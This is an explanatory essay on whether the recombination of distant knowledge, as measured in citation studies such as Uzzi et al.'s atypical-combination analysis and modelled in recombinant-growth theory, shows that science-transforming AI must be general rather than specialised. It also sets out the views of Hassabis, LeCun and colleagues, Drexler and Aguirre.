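# Recombination of distant knowledge in scientific breakthroughs, and whether it shows that transformative AI must be general

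## What it means to recombine distant knowledge, and the argument about general AI

Recombination means making something new by joining existing pieces of knowledge. Economists, psychologists and historians have used the idea for more than a century to explain where inventions and discoveries come from, and researchers now try to measure it using large databases of papers and patents. They are especially interested in distant combinations, whose parts people rarely bring together. The idea also features in a debate about artificial intelligence. Companies hope to build AI that speeds up all of science, and people disagree about whether that would take one system with knowledge of many fields or whether a collection of narrow systems would be enough.

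The antibiotic halicin is a simple example of recombination. In 2019 Regina Barzilay and her team at MIT used deep learning, in which a layered neural network learns patterns from data, to search a large digital library of molecules for new antibiotics. They found that halicin, which earlier researchers had studied as a diabetes treatment and then dropped, was potent against drug-resistant bacteria. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), an essay by the head of science at the AI company Google DeepMind, presents the discovery mainly as an example of speed, since the search took only hours. It is also an example of recombination, because the molecule and the knowledge of how to test a compound on resistant strains both already existed, but nobody had put them together.

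The idea is much older than the databases. In 1908 the mathematician Henri Poincaré, writing about how he came to his own theorems, described invention as choosing the useful combinations from a great many useless ones, and thought that the most fertile often draw on domains that are far apart. A few years later the economist Joseph Schumpeter defined innovation as carrying out "new combinations" of materials and productive means. In *The Act of Creation* (1964), the writer Arthur Koestler coined the word "bisociation" for seeing one thing in two normally separate frames of reference, and applied it to jokes as well as science. By then the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick had turned the idea into a test. Mednick held that the more remote the elements of a useful combination, the more creative the thinking behind it, and asked people to find the one word that links three others. For example, "cheese"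 links "rat", "blue" and "cottage".

### What researchers count

Poincaré and Koestler could argue from anecdotes. Anyone who wants statistics has to decide what to count, and researchers have decided differently.

The unit of recombination is the knowledge component, which researchers define in different ways. People who study scientific papers often treat each journal in a reference list as one component, though some use keywords. People who study patents use the technology classes that patent offices assign. Psychologists and historians usually mean a concept, such as feedback or natural selection.

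Two components can be distant because people have seldom used them together, or because they are dissimilar by some stated measure, such as how little vocabulary two fields share. Rarity has to be judged against a baseline, because two small journals will seldom appear in the same reference list whatever their subjects. The usual baseline is a null model, a randomised version of the data that shows how often a pair would occur by chance. Suppose two journals appear together in 12 reference lists. If they appear together in about 40 after all the references are shuffled, with each journal cited as often as before, then 12 is low and the pair counts as an atypical combination. It would be high if shuffling put them together in only 5.

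Whether a combination counts as distant can depend on the unit of analysis. The halicin discovery connected diabetes drugs with antibiotics, which a coarse classification would group together as medicines and a finer one would separate. An analyst who took the components to be deep learning and bacteriology would find them far apart on almost any scale. A finding about distant journals therefore need not hold for distant patent classes or distant ideas.

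Impact usually means the number of citations a work receives from later papers or patents. A hit paper is one in the top 1, 5 or 10 per cent by that count, depending on the study. Citations measure how much other researchers use a work, which depends partly on its merit and partly on how many people work in the field.

"Breakthrough" is the loosest of these words. It ordinarily means a result that changes what a field can do, which researchers have to approximate using the extreme top of the citation ranking, prizes or expert judgement. A hit can fall well short of a breakthrough. With a 5 per cent cut-off, a set of 100,000 papers contains 5,000 hits by definition, and few readers would call all of them breakthroughs.

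### The argument in three steps

Some people infer from all this what kind of AI science needs. The inference concerns transformative AI, a term for AI whose effects on society would rival those of the industrial revolution, and in particular AI that would transform research. It runs:

1. High-impact work often joins distant knowledge.
2. Joining distant knowledge requires one system that is competent in both fields.
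3. An AI that transforms science must therefore be broadly competent.

Citation and patent records provide direct evidence for or against the first line. That line includes the word "often", so it allows for important work that stays within a single field.

The last line does not quite follow from the two lines above it, because competence in two fields is far from competence in many. The missing premise is that we don't know in advance which fields will turn out to matter to each other. A hundred fields form 4,950 pairs, and nobody would build a separate two-field system for each pair. A general-purpose model, meaning one AI model trained on material from many fields and usable for many kinds of task, would cover them all.

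The argument, though, depends mostly on its second premise, that joining distant knowledge requires one system competent in both fields. Someone can accept every finding about the value of distant combinations and still deny that a single person or model must know both fields. Taken literally, the premise fails if there is even one well-documented discovery made without such a system. A more cautious version is that one broadly competent system will find distant connections more often, sooner, or at less cost than specialists with good links between them. That version is harder to refute, but it shows only that general AI would have an advantage, and leaves open whether the advantage is large enough to matter.

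Knowledge from two distant subjects can come together in at least three places. One is a single mind or model that knows both subjects. Another is a team whose members each know one subject and explain it to the others. A third is a tool or text that carries knowledge from people who have it to people who do not.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, illustrates both the team and the tool. Kohli says machine-learning researchers built it over several years, working closely with structural biologists. The company then put predictions for more than two hundred million proteins into a free database. More than three million scientists have used it, for work on malaria, enzymes that break down plastic and the survival of honeybees. A bee researcher who looks up a structure is applying machine learning without having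 to know any. Halicin also involved both, since a team built the model and a library of molecules supplied the diabetes compound.

Someone still has to see that the tool or text is relevant, but recognising a useful result from another field takes much less competence than producing it. Much of the dispute over the second premise is about whether "competent" means able to recognise such a result or able to produce it.

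### Breadth and autonomy

A system's breadth is the number of fields it has knowledge of, and its autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out actions without a person's direction. A system can have one without the other, but discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often conflate them.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and capability in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* (2025). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but has little generality or capability. A small language model is general, but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, is highly capable within one narrow task. Aguirre wants to prevent systems that have all three properties in full.

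Machine translation shows that a system can have broad knowledge with almost no autonomy. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) points out that a perfect translator would need to understand sport, technical subjects, cultural references and human motives, because texts cover all of these. But its task would be tightly bounded, since it would only convert one string of characters into another. Drexler cites a Google system trained on 12 language pairs at once. It had no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than a system for a single pair, and its translations were reasonably close in quality to those of the best single-pair systems. It also encoded sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever their language.

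So the recombination argument, if it succeeds, shows that AI needs breadth. A broad model need not act on its own, since a chemist could ask it questions and decide alone what to do with the answers. But if a person must first name the two fields worth comparing, that person has already made part of the connection. A system meant to find unsuspected connections therefore needs some freedom to choose where to look. That might only mean letting it search a library unprompted, which is far less freedom than it would need to run a laboratory.

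### The case for general systems

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, makes a forecast close to the first premise. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he praises Aristotle and Leonardo da Vinci for seeing no boundaries between subjects. He expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining disparate fields, and he expects AI to help by finding what they have in common.

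Kohli offers a cautious version of the second premise. Scientists train deeply and narrowly, polymaths are rare, and almost nobody is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics. An AI system can draw on both literatures together, which in Kohli's view gives it a unique ability to make new connections. Kohli does not claim that specialists working together could never find the same links.

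Hassabis also has a reason for aiming at generality that doesn't involve recombination. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. Humans built telescopes and jets with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he cares about the potential to learn almost anything. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In early 2026 he said that no existing system could.

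The two men differ on autonomy. Hassabis said that for the next decade or so people should think of AI as a tool, with the hypotheses coming from human experts. Kohli also calls current systems tools, but describes a shift already under way to "agentic" AI, which takes a more autonomous part in discovery and proposes its own hypotheses. He describes agentic AI as more general than specialist models, which are built for a single domain or task. But their company also builds specialist models. Hassabis looks for problems with a vast space of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to optimise. Specialist models can succeed on such problems.

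AlphaProof, the company's system for mathematics, combines a language model with the learning method that had earlier mastered chess and Go. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. People had written few formal proofs for it to learn from, so Kohli's team adapted Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to translate ordinary problem statements into Lean. The general model thus produces training material for the specialized one. Kohli nevertheless expects future systems to become increasingly general. Hassabis has no doubt that foundation models, large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses, will be the central component of any AGI.

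### The case for specialised systems

The most direct opposition comes from *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). One of its four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. In December 2025, Hassabis had accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. The four reply that humans have neither, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is the best human chess player but plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. They add that even if a brain could in principle compute anything, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

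Their first argument for specialised machines is that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks has less for each. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, on which no single learning method works best for every problem. (Hassabis cites the same theorem but concludes only that some specialisation is unavoidable.) Their third argument is negative transfer, in which training a network on several tasks at once makes it worse at some of them because the tasks compete for the same internal capacity. They give AlphaFold as an example of what focusing on one domain can achieve, and they doubt that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match AlphaFold on proteins unless it had specialised parts.

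How far this counts against the recombination argument depends on how much distant fields have in common, since Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Proteins and laundry presumably share very little. People who expect a lot from distant combinations are betting that some remote fields share more than anyone has noticed.

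The four propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal, rather than a fixed set of narrow programs. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks they cannot, and the four would measure it by how fast it picks up new skills. Many people would call such a system general. For scientific discovery, they recommend building the strongest possible specialist systems and, where necessary, combining them into larger systems with deliberately engineered coordination. They do not explain how engineers would coordinate two specialist systems when nobody yet suspects that their fields are connected.

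Drexler had worked out a version of the composed system seven years earlier, under the name comprehensive AI services. No single service, whether driving a car or proving a theorem, needs every competence. Society needs the ability to develop new services as demand arises, and AI can provide that too. Drexler observed that developers already combine separate components for vision, planning and speech into one product. He disputes the assumption that general intelligence has to take the form of one autonomous agent, and regards a sufficiently broad and well-integrated set of services as general AI. He also expected specialized systems to draw on one another's knowledge. For example, he suggested that a module for the history of chemistry would do better with access to models trained on chemistry and on general history.

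Drexler wrote his 2019 report just before large language models took off. About four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum at about the same time, is more critical, arguing that Drexler neglected foundation models and so left readers imagining a separate model, trained from scratch, for each task in the economy. If most specialist systems are adaptations of one broad model, the two camps become harder to distinguish.

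Campaigners for "tool AI" favour specialised systems for safety reasons. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, contrasts controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education with the race to superintelligence. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that better nuclear physics does not require an AI nuclear physicist, since human physicists would make good use of better tools. He also accepts broad systems that only answer questions, and composite systems that are general and powerful as a whole but in which no component comes close to AGI and people can monitor how the parts work together.

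Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist and colleague of Aguirre's, raises a different doubt. In *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, a March 2026 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, she argues that poor data, misaligned incentives and the complexity of biology hold back cancer research more than a lack of intelligence does. If she is right, a machine that made every possible connection between existing fields would still face the same obstacles.

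Aguirre concedes that cures for many diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this a real drawback. He would accept the delay because, if AGI does offer benefits that tools cannot, people could still get them later, once they knew how to build it safely.

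## Mathematical models of the search for new combinations

N ideas can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten ideas make 45 pairs and 1,000 ideas make 499,500. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this arithmetic. He compared invention to cross-pollinating existing plants at an agricultural research station to get better varieties. He concluded that people's ability to process potential ideas into usable form ultimately limits growth much more than their ability to think of new ones.

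*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on these models, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 per cent of pairs are useful. Testing all 4,950 pairs adds 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which add 61 more. Growth looks steady for a few rounds and then explodes, with about 1.6 million untried pairs in one round and 153 million in the next. If each test costs $1 million, the whole US economy of 2020 could have paid for only 21 million tests a year. Once there are more untried pairs than the budget can cover, extra ideas make no difference and growth depends on the budget.

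Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, model the mechanism more exactly. The chance that a pair of ideas becomes useful knowledge is zero without research spending and rises with spending, with diminishing returns. Pairs multiply faster than income, so the money available for each pair shrinks, as does its chance of success. In the long run, a growing economy settles at a constant growth rate.

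This makes the ability to pick good pairs valuable, but it doesn't show whether distance matters, because near and far pairs have the same prospects in Weitzman's model. Pairs in that model also either work or fail. Charles Jones, in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), instead gives every combination a productivity, which may be very low. He repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof, on hearing how many combinations are possible, asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. In Jones's model people use only the best combination they have found, so rare, extreme results matter most.

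### Why a riskier search can find more breakthroughs

When only the best results count, a wide spread of outcomes can be worth more than a good average. Suppose, for illustration, that the values of near and far combinations both follow a normal bell curve. Near combinations have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Far combinations have a lower average, −0.5, but a larger standard deviation, 1.5.

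| Value of the combination | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Above 3 | 0.135% | 0.98% |
| Below −2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Near and far trials reach a value of 1 equally often, because it is one standard deviation above the average for each. A value of 3 is three standard deviations above the near average but only 2.33 above the far one. If a breakthrough is any value above 3, a thousand near trials produce 1.35 breakthroughs on average, and a thousand far trials produce 9.8. The far trials also produce seven times as many results below −2.

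Far search is therefore worthwhile only if researchers lose little when a combination fails. If they had to keep every result, they would do better with near combinations, which at least average 0. In practice they can usually abandon a bad combination, but the trial still uses part of their budget. On a fixed budget, far search finds more breakthroughs only if a far trial costs less than about 7.3 times as much as a near one.

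Someone must also recognise the successes. If reviewers notice every near breakthrough but only one in ten of the far ones, a thousand far trials yield 0.98 recognised breakthroughs, fewer than the 1.35 from a thousand near trials. The effects of cost and recognition multiply. If far trials cost three times as much and reviewers notice half of the successes, far search still yields slightly more recognised breakthroughs for the same money, but at four times the cost it yields fewer.

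The result is also sensitive to the spread. With a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1.5, far combinations would exceed 3 only about 0.18 per cent of the time, barely more often than near ones. Only data, such as Lee Fleming's on patents, can show how large the real spread is.

### Rugged landscapes

Inventors usually start with something that works and change it, rather than drawing combinations at random. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman devised a model of this kind of search, the NK model, to study evolution. N is the number of components in a design, each either present or absent, so there are 2^N possible designs. K is the number of other components that affect how much each component contributes to the design's value. Kauffman assigned the contributions at random and defined a design's value as their average.

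The designs form a landscape in which height represents value and neighbouring designs differ in one component. When K is 0, whether a component is worth having doesn't depend on the others, so a searcher who changes one component at a time and keeps every improvement will reach the only peak, which is the best design. As K rises, each change also alters what other components contribute, and the landscape becomes rugged, with many separate peaks. When K is at its maximum, every component affects every other, and the heights of neighbouring designs are unrelated. A design with 10 components then has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than all 10 of its neighbours, so about 93 of the 1,024 possible designs are peaks.

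Local search gets stuck on these lower peaks. For example, an engineer might have a petrol engine with spark plugs when a diesel engine, which ignites its fuel by compression, would be better. Putting diesel fuel in the existing engine makes it worse, and so does replacing the spark plugs with compression while keeping the petrol, so the engineer has to change the fuel and the ignition at the same time.

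A long jump changes many components at once and could in principle land on a higher peak. On a very rugged landscape, though, the value of a distant design is unrelated to the value of the current one, so the jump is a random draw. If the current design is better than 99 per cent of the others, 99 jumps in 100 lead to a worse one. The chance of improvement also falls as the search continues. Jones shows that after 1,000 independent draws, the next has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating the best so far, whatever the distribution of values. Long jumps are therefore most useful early on, when the current design is poor.

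The length of a jump in Kauffman's model depends on how many components change, not on how distant their fields are. Adding one component from a remote field is therefore a short step, while redesigning a machine entirely from familiar parts is a long jump. The model gives a reason to expect trouble when the parts of a combination interact strongly, which may or may not happen more often when they come from distant fields.

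### Teams that search in different ways

A searcher who gets stuck may not need to jump if a colleague searches differently. Lu Hong and Scott Page explored this with a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In the simulation, many points on a ring have random values, and each problem solver has a few fixed step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11. A solver tries each length in turn, moves if the point that far ahead has a higher value, and stops when no step leads to a higher value. Members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one stopped.

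Hong and Page found that a team picked at random from a diverse pool did better than a team of the best individual performers. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*, this held on average for groups of 10, 20 and 40. The best performers tend to search with similar step lengths, so they get stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called the pair's arguments "fundamentally flawed". Their theorem assumes that, for every imperfect solution, someone in the pool can improve it. It also assumes a single best type of solver, so a team of top performers from a large enough pool consists of copies of that type. Wherever those copies get stuck, a large random team will include someone who can improve the solution. On this objection, the conclusion does little more than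 restate the assumptions. Thompson also attributed the random teams' success in the simulation to randomness, not diversity.

Defenders reply that random selection helps because it brings in different methods, and that a team chosen deliberately for its variety would have the same advantage. This is a fair defense of the simulation, but it doesn't make the theorem's assumptions more realistic. The simulated result also depends on the ring's values being completely random. On smoother landscapes, with the other settings unchanged, teams of the best performers win, though a larger stock of possible methods can give randomly selected teams the advantage again. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and judged them inadequate for weighing diversity against ability. They accept that diversity may sometimes win, but think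 these models cannot show when.

The simulation shows that a team can reach solutions none of its members would find alone, even though nobody learns anyone else's method. Page, in *Making the Difference*, attributes the gains from diversity to combining people's tools rather than merely spreading risk. But the simulated solvers can all read the position a colleague hands over and agree on its value, while a chemist and a historian might be unable to do either.

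### AI as a predictor of what will work

The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl have spent several years adding AI to models of this kind. In their first version, *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2019), a researcher can reach only part of the world's knowledge, and that share shrinks as knowledge grows. If the world has A ideas, the researcher can reach A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ at 0.5, the researcher can reach 100 ideas out of 10,000 (1 per cent), but only 1,000 out of a million (0.1 per cent).

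The number of combinations the researcher could form, Z, doubles with each additional idea the researcher can reach. Discoveries are proportional to (Z^θ − 1)/θ, where θ measures how well the researcher can search these combinations. As θ falls towards zero, the expression approaches the logarithm of Z, and discoveries grow only in proportion to the number of ideas the researcher can reach. This is like changing one component at a time in Kauffman's landscape. With 20 components, a local searcher can try 20 neighbouring designs out of more than a million.

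AI tools that find relevant papers raise φ, while those that predict which combinations will work raise θ. In the model, better access raises the growth rate permanently, but better prediction raises it only temporarily. This difference is weak support for favouring breadth over specialised prediction, because it follows largely from the assumption that the number of combinations will eventually be too large for any predictor to handle, and because a good search engine can improve access without being a general intelligence.

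Their next model, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), deals with costly tests. A predictor gives each candidate a probability of success, and the researcher tests the candidates from most to least promising. The researcher stops after the first success, or when the expected gain from the next test is less than its cost.

Suppose a success is worth 1, a test costs 0.05, and there are five candidates. A poor predictor gives each a 10 per cent chance. The researcher is willing to test all five, and has a 41 per cent chance of success after an average of 4.1 tests. A better predictor might give them 30, 10, 6, 2 and 2 per cent. Only the first three are now worth testing. The chance of success is still 41 per cent, but the average number of tests falls to 2.3.

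When successes differ in value, the researcher in the model should also favour risk. If two candidates have the same expected value and cost the same to test, the researcher should start with the one that has the lower probability of success and the higher payoff. Weitzman proved the general result in 1979, reasoning that finding a high payoff early ends the search.

Agrawal and colleagues designed the 2023 model for narrow tools that search a fixed space, such as all molecules of a certain kind. They thought their earlier model, in which AI helps to combine ideas, might suit systems approaching human-like general intelligence. *AI in Science* (2026) combines both kinds of search. It models research productivity as the product of four terms: question generation, idea generation, design generation and testing. In drug discovery, an idea identifies a set of molecules that might bind to a faulty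 protein, and a design is one particular molecule. Ideas come from combining existing knowledge, so distant fields would presumably be combined mostly at the idea stage.

The economists think AI's greatest success so far has been in design, with AlphaFold as the main example. If one suggested molecule in 1,000 works, a team needs 1,000 tests on average to find one, and a tool that raises the rate to one in 100 cuts this to 100. They expect human judgement to remain indispensable for choosing which ideas to combine, but this is an assumption of the model, not a result. An AI that chose well would raise the second term.

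Oettl's April 2026 slides, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, emphasise bottlenecks. AI can screen billions of molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years. The equation captures this only partly because it multiplies its terms, so a tenfold gain at one stage raises the total tenfold, however slow the other stages are.

The economist Joshua Gans modeled how far from existing knowledge researchers choose to work once they have AI. Under some conditions, they go exactly as far as the AI's abilities extend, so AI doesn't always make research more adventurous.

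### Whether one searcher must hold all the components

Of these models, only the basic version of the 2019 one requires a single researcher to have access to every component of a discovery. Weitzman and Jones model whole economies and do not specify who combines the ideas. The NK model requires measuring how good the complete design is, but this can be done on a test bench without understanding the parts. The 2023 model requires one predictor that covers all the candidates, and a specialist model can serve as that predictor when the space of designs is fixed.

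Agrawal and colleagues also extended their 2019 model to teams. Two researchers who each know ten ideas, with none in common, can each form 1,024 combinations alone, counting single ideas and the empty set, and 1,048,576 together. This assumes that they can search their pooled knowledge as freely as one mind could. Assembling the team is difficult because an organiser must have a relationship with every member. If the chance of each relationship is 50 per cent, a given team of five is possible only about 3 per cent of the time.

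The best formal case for general AI probably starts from this model, because a system that already knows all five subjects doesn't need to assemble a team. But making it easier to connect specialists, human or artificial, also raises the probability that a team can form. If each relationship has a 90 per cent chance of forming, the team of five is possible 59 per cent of the time.

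## Unusual pairs of references in highly cited papers

Models can show why distant combinations would produce breakthroughs if their values varied widely, but testing whether they do requires records of real research. In the best-known study of those records, *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) analysed 17.9 million papers from all fields in the Web of Science, a large database of journal articles. They concluded that papers are most likely to be highly cited when they draw mainly on very familiar combinations of earlier work but also include some unusual ones. Such papers were nearly twice as likely as the average paper to be highly cited. However, roughly half or more of the highly cited papers in the same data lacked the unusual combinations.

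### How the score works

Uzzi and colleagues took every pair of references in a paper's list and noted which two journals had published them. They then added up the pairs from all papers published in the same year to get an observed count for each pair of journals. The database covered 15,613 journals, so about 122 million pairs were possible.

For the null model, a computer repeatedly swapped citations between papers. If two papers from 2002 each cited something from 2000, they could exchange those references. Every paper therefore kept the number and age of its references, and received as many citations as before, but subject matter no longer had any influence on who cited whom. Ten such shuffles of the whole database gave each journal pair an expected count and a standard deviation. The pair's score is then:

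z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

Uzzi and colleagues call a journal pair conventional if its z-score is positive, meaning that the pair is more common than chance would predict, and atypical if its z-score is negative. In 1980, for example, the organic chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Raw counts would be misleading, as 1995 figures in *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2017) illustrate. *Nature* appeared a similar number of times with *Journal of Climate* (2,720) and *Monthly Weather Review* (2,226). But the shuffles predicted only about 1,392 appearances with *Journal of Climate*, so that pair is conventional (z = 47.3). They predicted about 3,779 with *Monthly Weather Review*, so that pair is atypical (z = −24.6).

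Uzzi and colleagues reduced each paper's list of z-scores to two numbers. The median describes the paper's ordinary pairs, and they counted a paper as highly conventional if its median was in the upper half for all papers. The 10th percentile, the value that a tenth of the paper's pairs fall below, describes its more unusual pairs. If it is negative, the paper has what they call high tail novelty, or more simply an atypical tail.

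A single reference can give a paper an atypical tail. In a list of 20 references, one work from an unrelated journal appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, which is exactly a tenth. In a list of 40, it appears in only 39 of 780, so the paper would need two or three such references.

"Highly conventional" is a relative term too. Half of all papers in the 1990s had a median z above 99.5, and only 2.67 per cent had one below zero. So even in the less conventional half, almost all papers have typical pairs that are more common than chance would predict.

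### Which papers became hits

Uzzi and colleagues defined a hit as a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations over its first eight years. The table gives their hit rates for papers published from 1990 to 2000, along with the size of each group. The last column is each group's size multiplied by its hit rate.

| Typical pairs | Atypical tail | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Share of all hits |
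|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | Yes | 6.7% | 9.11 | 12% |
| Highly conventional | No | 44% | 5.82 | 51% |
| Less conventional | Yes | 26% | 5.33 | 28% |
| Less conventional | No | 23% | 2.05 | 9% |

The study is famous for the combination of high conventionality and an atypical tail, which has by far the highest hit rate. But few papers have this combination, so it accounts for only about one hit in eight. Half of all hits are highly conventional papers with no atypical tail, and including less conventional papers brings the share of hits without an atypical tail to about 60 per cent.

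That figure is approximate. Uzzi and colleagues identify the groups by colour, and if the shares of 23 and 26 per cent are swapped, the figure rises to 63 per cent. They also report that 40.7 per cent of papers in the 1990s had an atypical tail, but the group sizes imply only 32.7 per cent. With the higher number and the same hit rates, the share of hits without an atypical tail falls to between 48 and 54 per cent, depending on which groups the extra papers belong to.

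Papers with an atypical tail are hits more often. Among highly conventional papers, the hit rate is 9.11 per 100 with an atypical tail and 5.82 without one. Among less conventional papers, the rates are 5.33 and 2.05. The difference across all papers is smaller, about 6.1 against 4.5, because four in five papers with an atypical tail are in the less conventional half, where hits are rarer.

The pattern also appeared in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, and when hits were defined as the top 1 or 10 per cent. Uzzi and colleagues divided papers into 33 groups by conventionality and number of authors, and adjusted for how often papers become hits in each field. In all 33 groups, papers with an atypical tail were more likely to be hits. The likelihood was highest for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality. These are still correlations, and very able researchers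 might both read more widely and attract more citations for other reasons.

Forty per cent of hits would still count as "often" in the first premise of the argument for general AI, if the journals in an atypical pair really come from distant fields.

### Atypical pairs and distant fields

Uzzi and colleagues checked this by comparing z-scores with the disciplines that the Web of Science assigns to journals. As expected, pairs from the same discipline had higher scores than pairs from different disciplines. But only 40.1 per cent of the interdisciplinary pairs were atypical in the 1990s. The rest occurred at least as often as chance would predict, presumably because many disciplines, such as epidemiology and statistics, regularly use each other's work.

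The sign of z can also differ between journal pairs that link nearly the same subjects. *Experientia* covered the natural sciences broadly, including much biology, and *Life Sciences* covers biomedicine, so both of the *Tetrahedron* pairs can link organic chemistry with biology. *Nature* also has opposite signs with two journals about the atmosphere. Because *Nature* publishes work from every science, a paper on storms that cites a *Nature* article on climate and an article from *Monthly Weather Review* adds to an "atypical" pair even though both articles are about the paper's own subject.

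Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans raised this problem in *Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects* (2014). They repeated the analysis with a different database, Scopus, and calculated the expected counts with a formula instead of shuffling. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2018) reports that *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* appeared in 9.4 per cent of the atypical combinations that Boyack and Klavans found. These three journals publish research from all fields, so a pair that includes one of them is weak evidence that a paper combined distant knowledge.

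Boyack and Klavans found the same overall trend. But they disputed the claim that it was nearly universal, pointing out that highly conventional papers with an atypical tail had the best hit rate in only 64.4 per cent of the 243 fields in the original study.

Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2015) came closest to a reply in *A New Method for Identifying Recombinations of Existing Knowledge*. They answered that the 64 per cent includes the fields with the most scientists, so the pattern holds for the vast majority of papers. Their field rankings offer a better defence, because in another 20 per cent of fields, less conventional papers with an atypical tail had the highest hit rate. Papers with an atypical tail, whether more or less conventional, therefore had the highest hit rate in about 85 per cent of fields. Neither point addresses the multidisciplinary journals.

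In their 2017 chapter, Mukherjee and colleagues themselves reported that geography is an exception. Only about a quarter of geography papers had an atypical tail, and they concluded that mixing novel and conventional combinations does not lead to high impact in the field. They seem to have based this mostly on comparing geography with physics and economics, which is weaker evidence than comparing geography papers with one another would be.

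In *New and atypical combinations*, Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) tested the atypicality measure on 230,854 physics articles from eight journals of the American Physical Society. Their checks included papers connected with Nobel Prizes and papers the society regards as milestones. They found that atypicality overlaps with established measures of interdisciplinarity, and argued that policymakers should reassess evidence that treats atypicality as novelty.

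The overlap matters less for the recombination argument, which is about joining fields. It is also consistent with the figure of 40.1 per cent, because most atypical pairs could cross disciplines even though most pairs that cross disciplines are not atypical. But if the measure mainly picks up interdisciplinarity, a high score doesn't show that anyone made a connection for the first time.

### Shuffling references within one discipline

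The null model may be a poor baseline. When references can move anywhere in the database, a shuffled paper on quantum physics may cite entomology or classical literature. Real papers mostly cite their own area, so almost any pair of journals from the same discipline looks extraordinarily common compared with the shuffled data. In the 1995 example, pairs of articles both from *Monthly Weather Review* occurred 28,685 times, against an expected 69, a z-score of more than 3,200.

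*Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) measured how unrealistic the shuffled papers were. Applied physics articles from 1985 contained one reference in total to work in genetics and heredity, but 1,496 after one shuffle of the whole database. About 80 per cent of references in the physical sciences are to other work in the physical sciences, but shuffling would reduce this to around 35 per cent.

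They therefore built separate null models for applied physics, immunology and metabolism, in which a reference could trade places only with others from the same set of papers. They ran 1,000 simulations of each set for 1985, 1995 and 2005. On a standard measure of mismatch, the original shuffling was about two to three times as far from the real citation patterns as the new models were. The choice of model also changed which combinations counted as unusual. In immunology, 28.6 per cent of journal pairs switched sign.

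The universal pattern disappeared with these narrower models. When Bradley and colleagues shuffled the whole database for 1995, highly conventional papers with an atypical tail had the best hit rate, just as Uzzi and colleagues had found. Within immunology and metabolism, however, highly conventional papers *without* an atypical tail had the best hit rate when a hit meant the top 1 per cent by citations, and the two kinds of highly conventional paper tied when it meant the top 10 per cent. In applied physics, less conventional papers with an atypical tail had the best hit rate at both cut-offs.

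Some of these differences are uncertain or vary by year. With hits defined as the top 1 per cent, immunology and applied physics had too few hits for a valid significance test. With hits defined as the top 10 per cent, less conventional applied physics papers with an atypical tail had a higher hit rate than highly conventional ones in 1995 (12.3 against 10.9 per cent), but a lower rate in 1985 and 2005. Bradley and colleagues studied only three areas, and they warn that a null model that fits better than the old one may still describe poorly how scientists cite.

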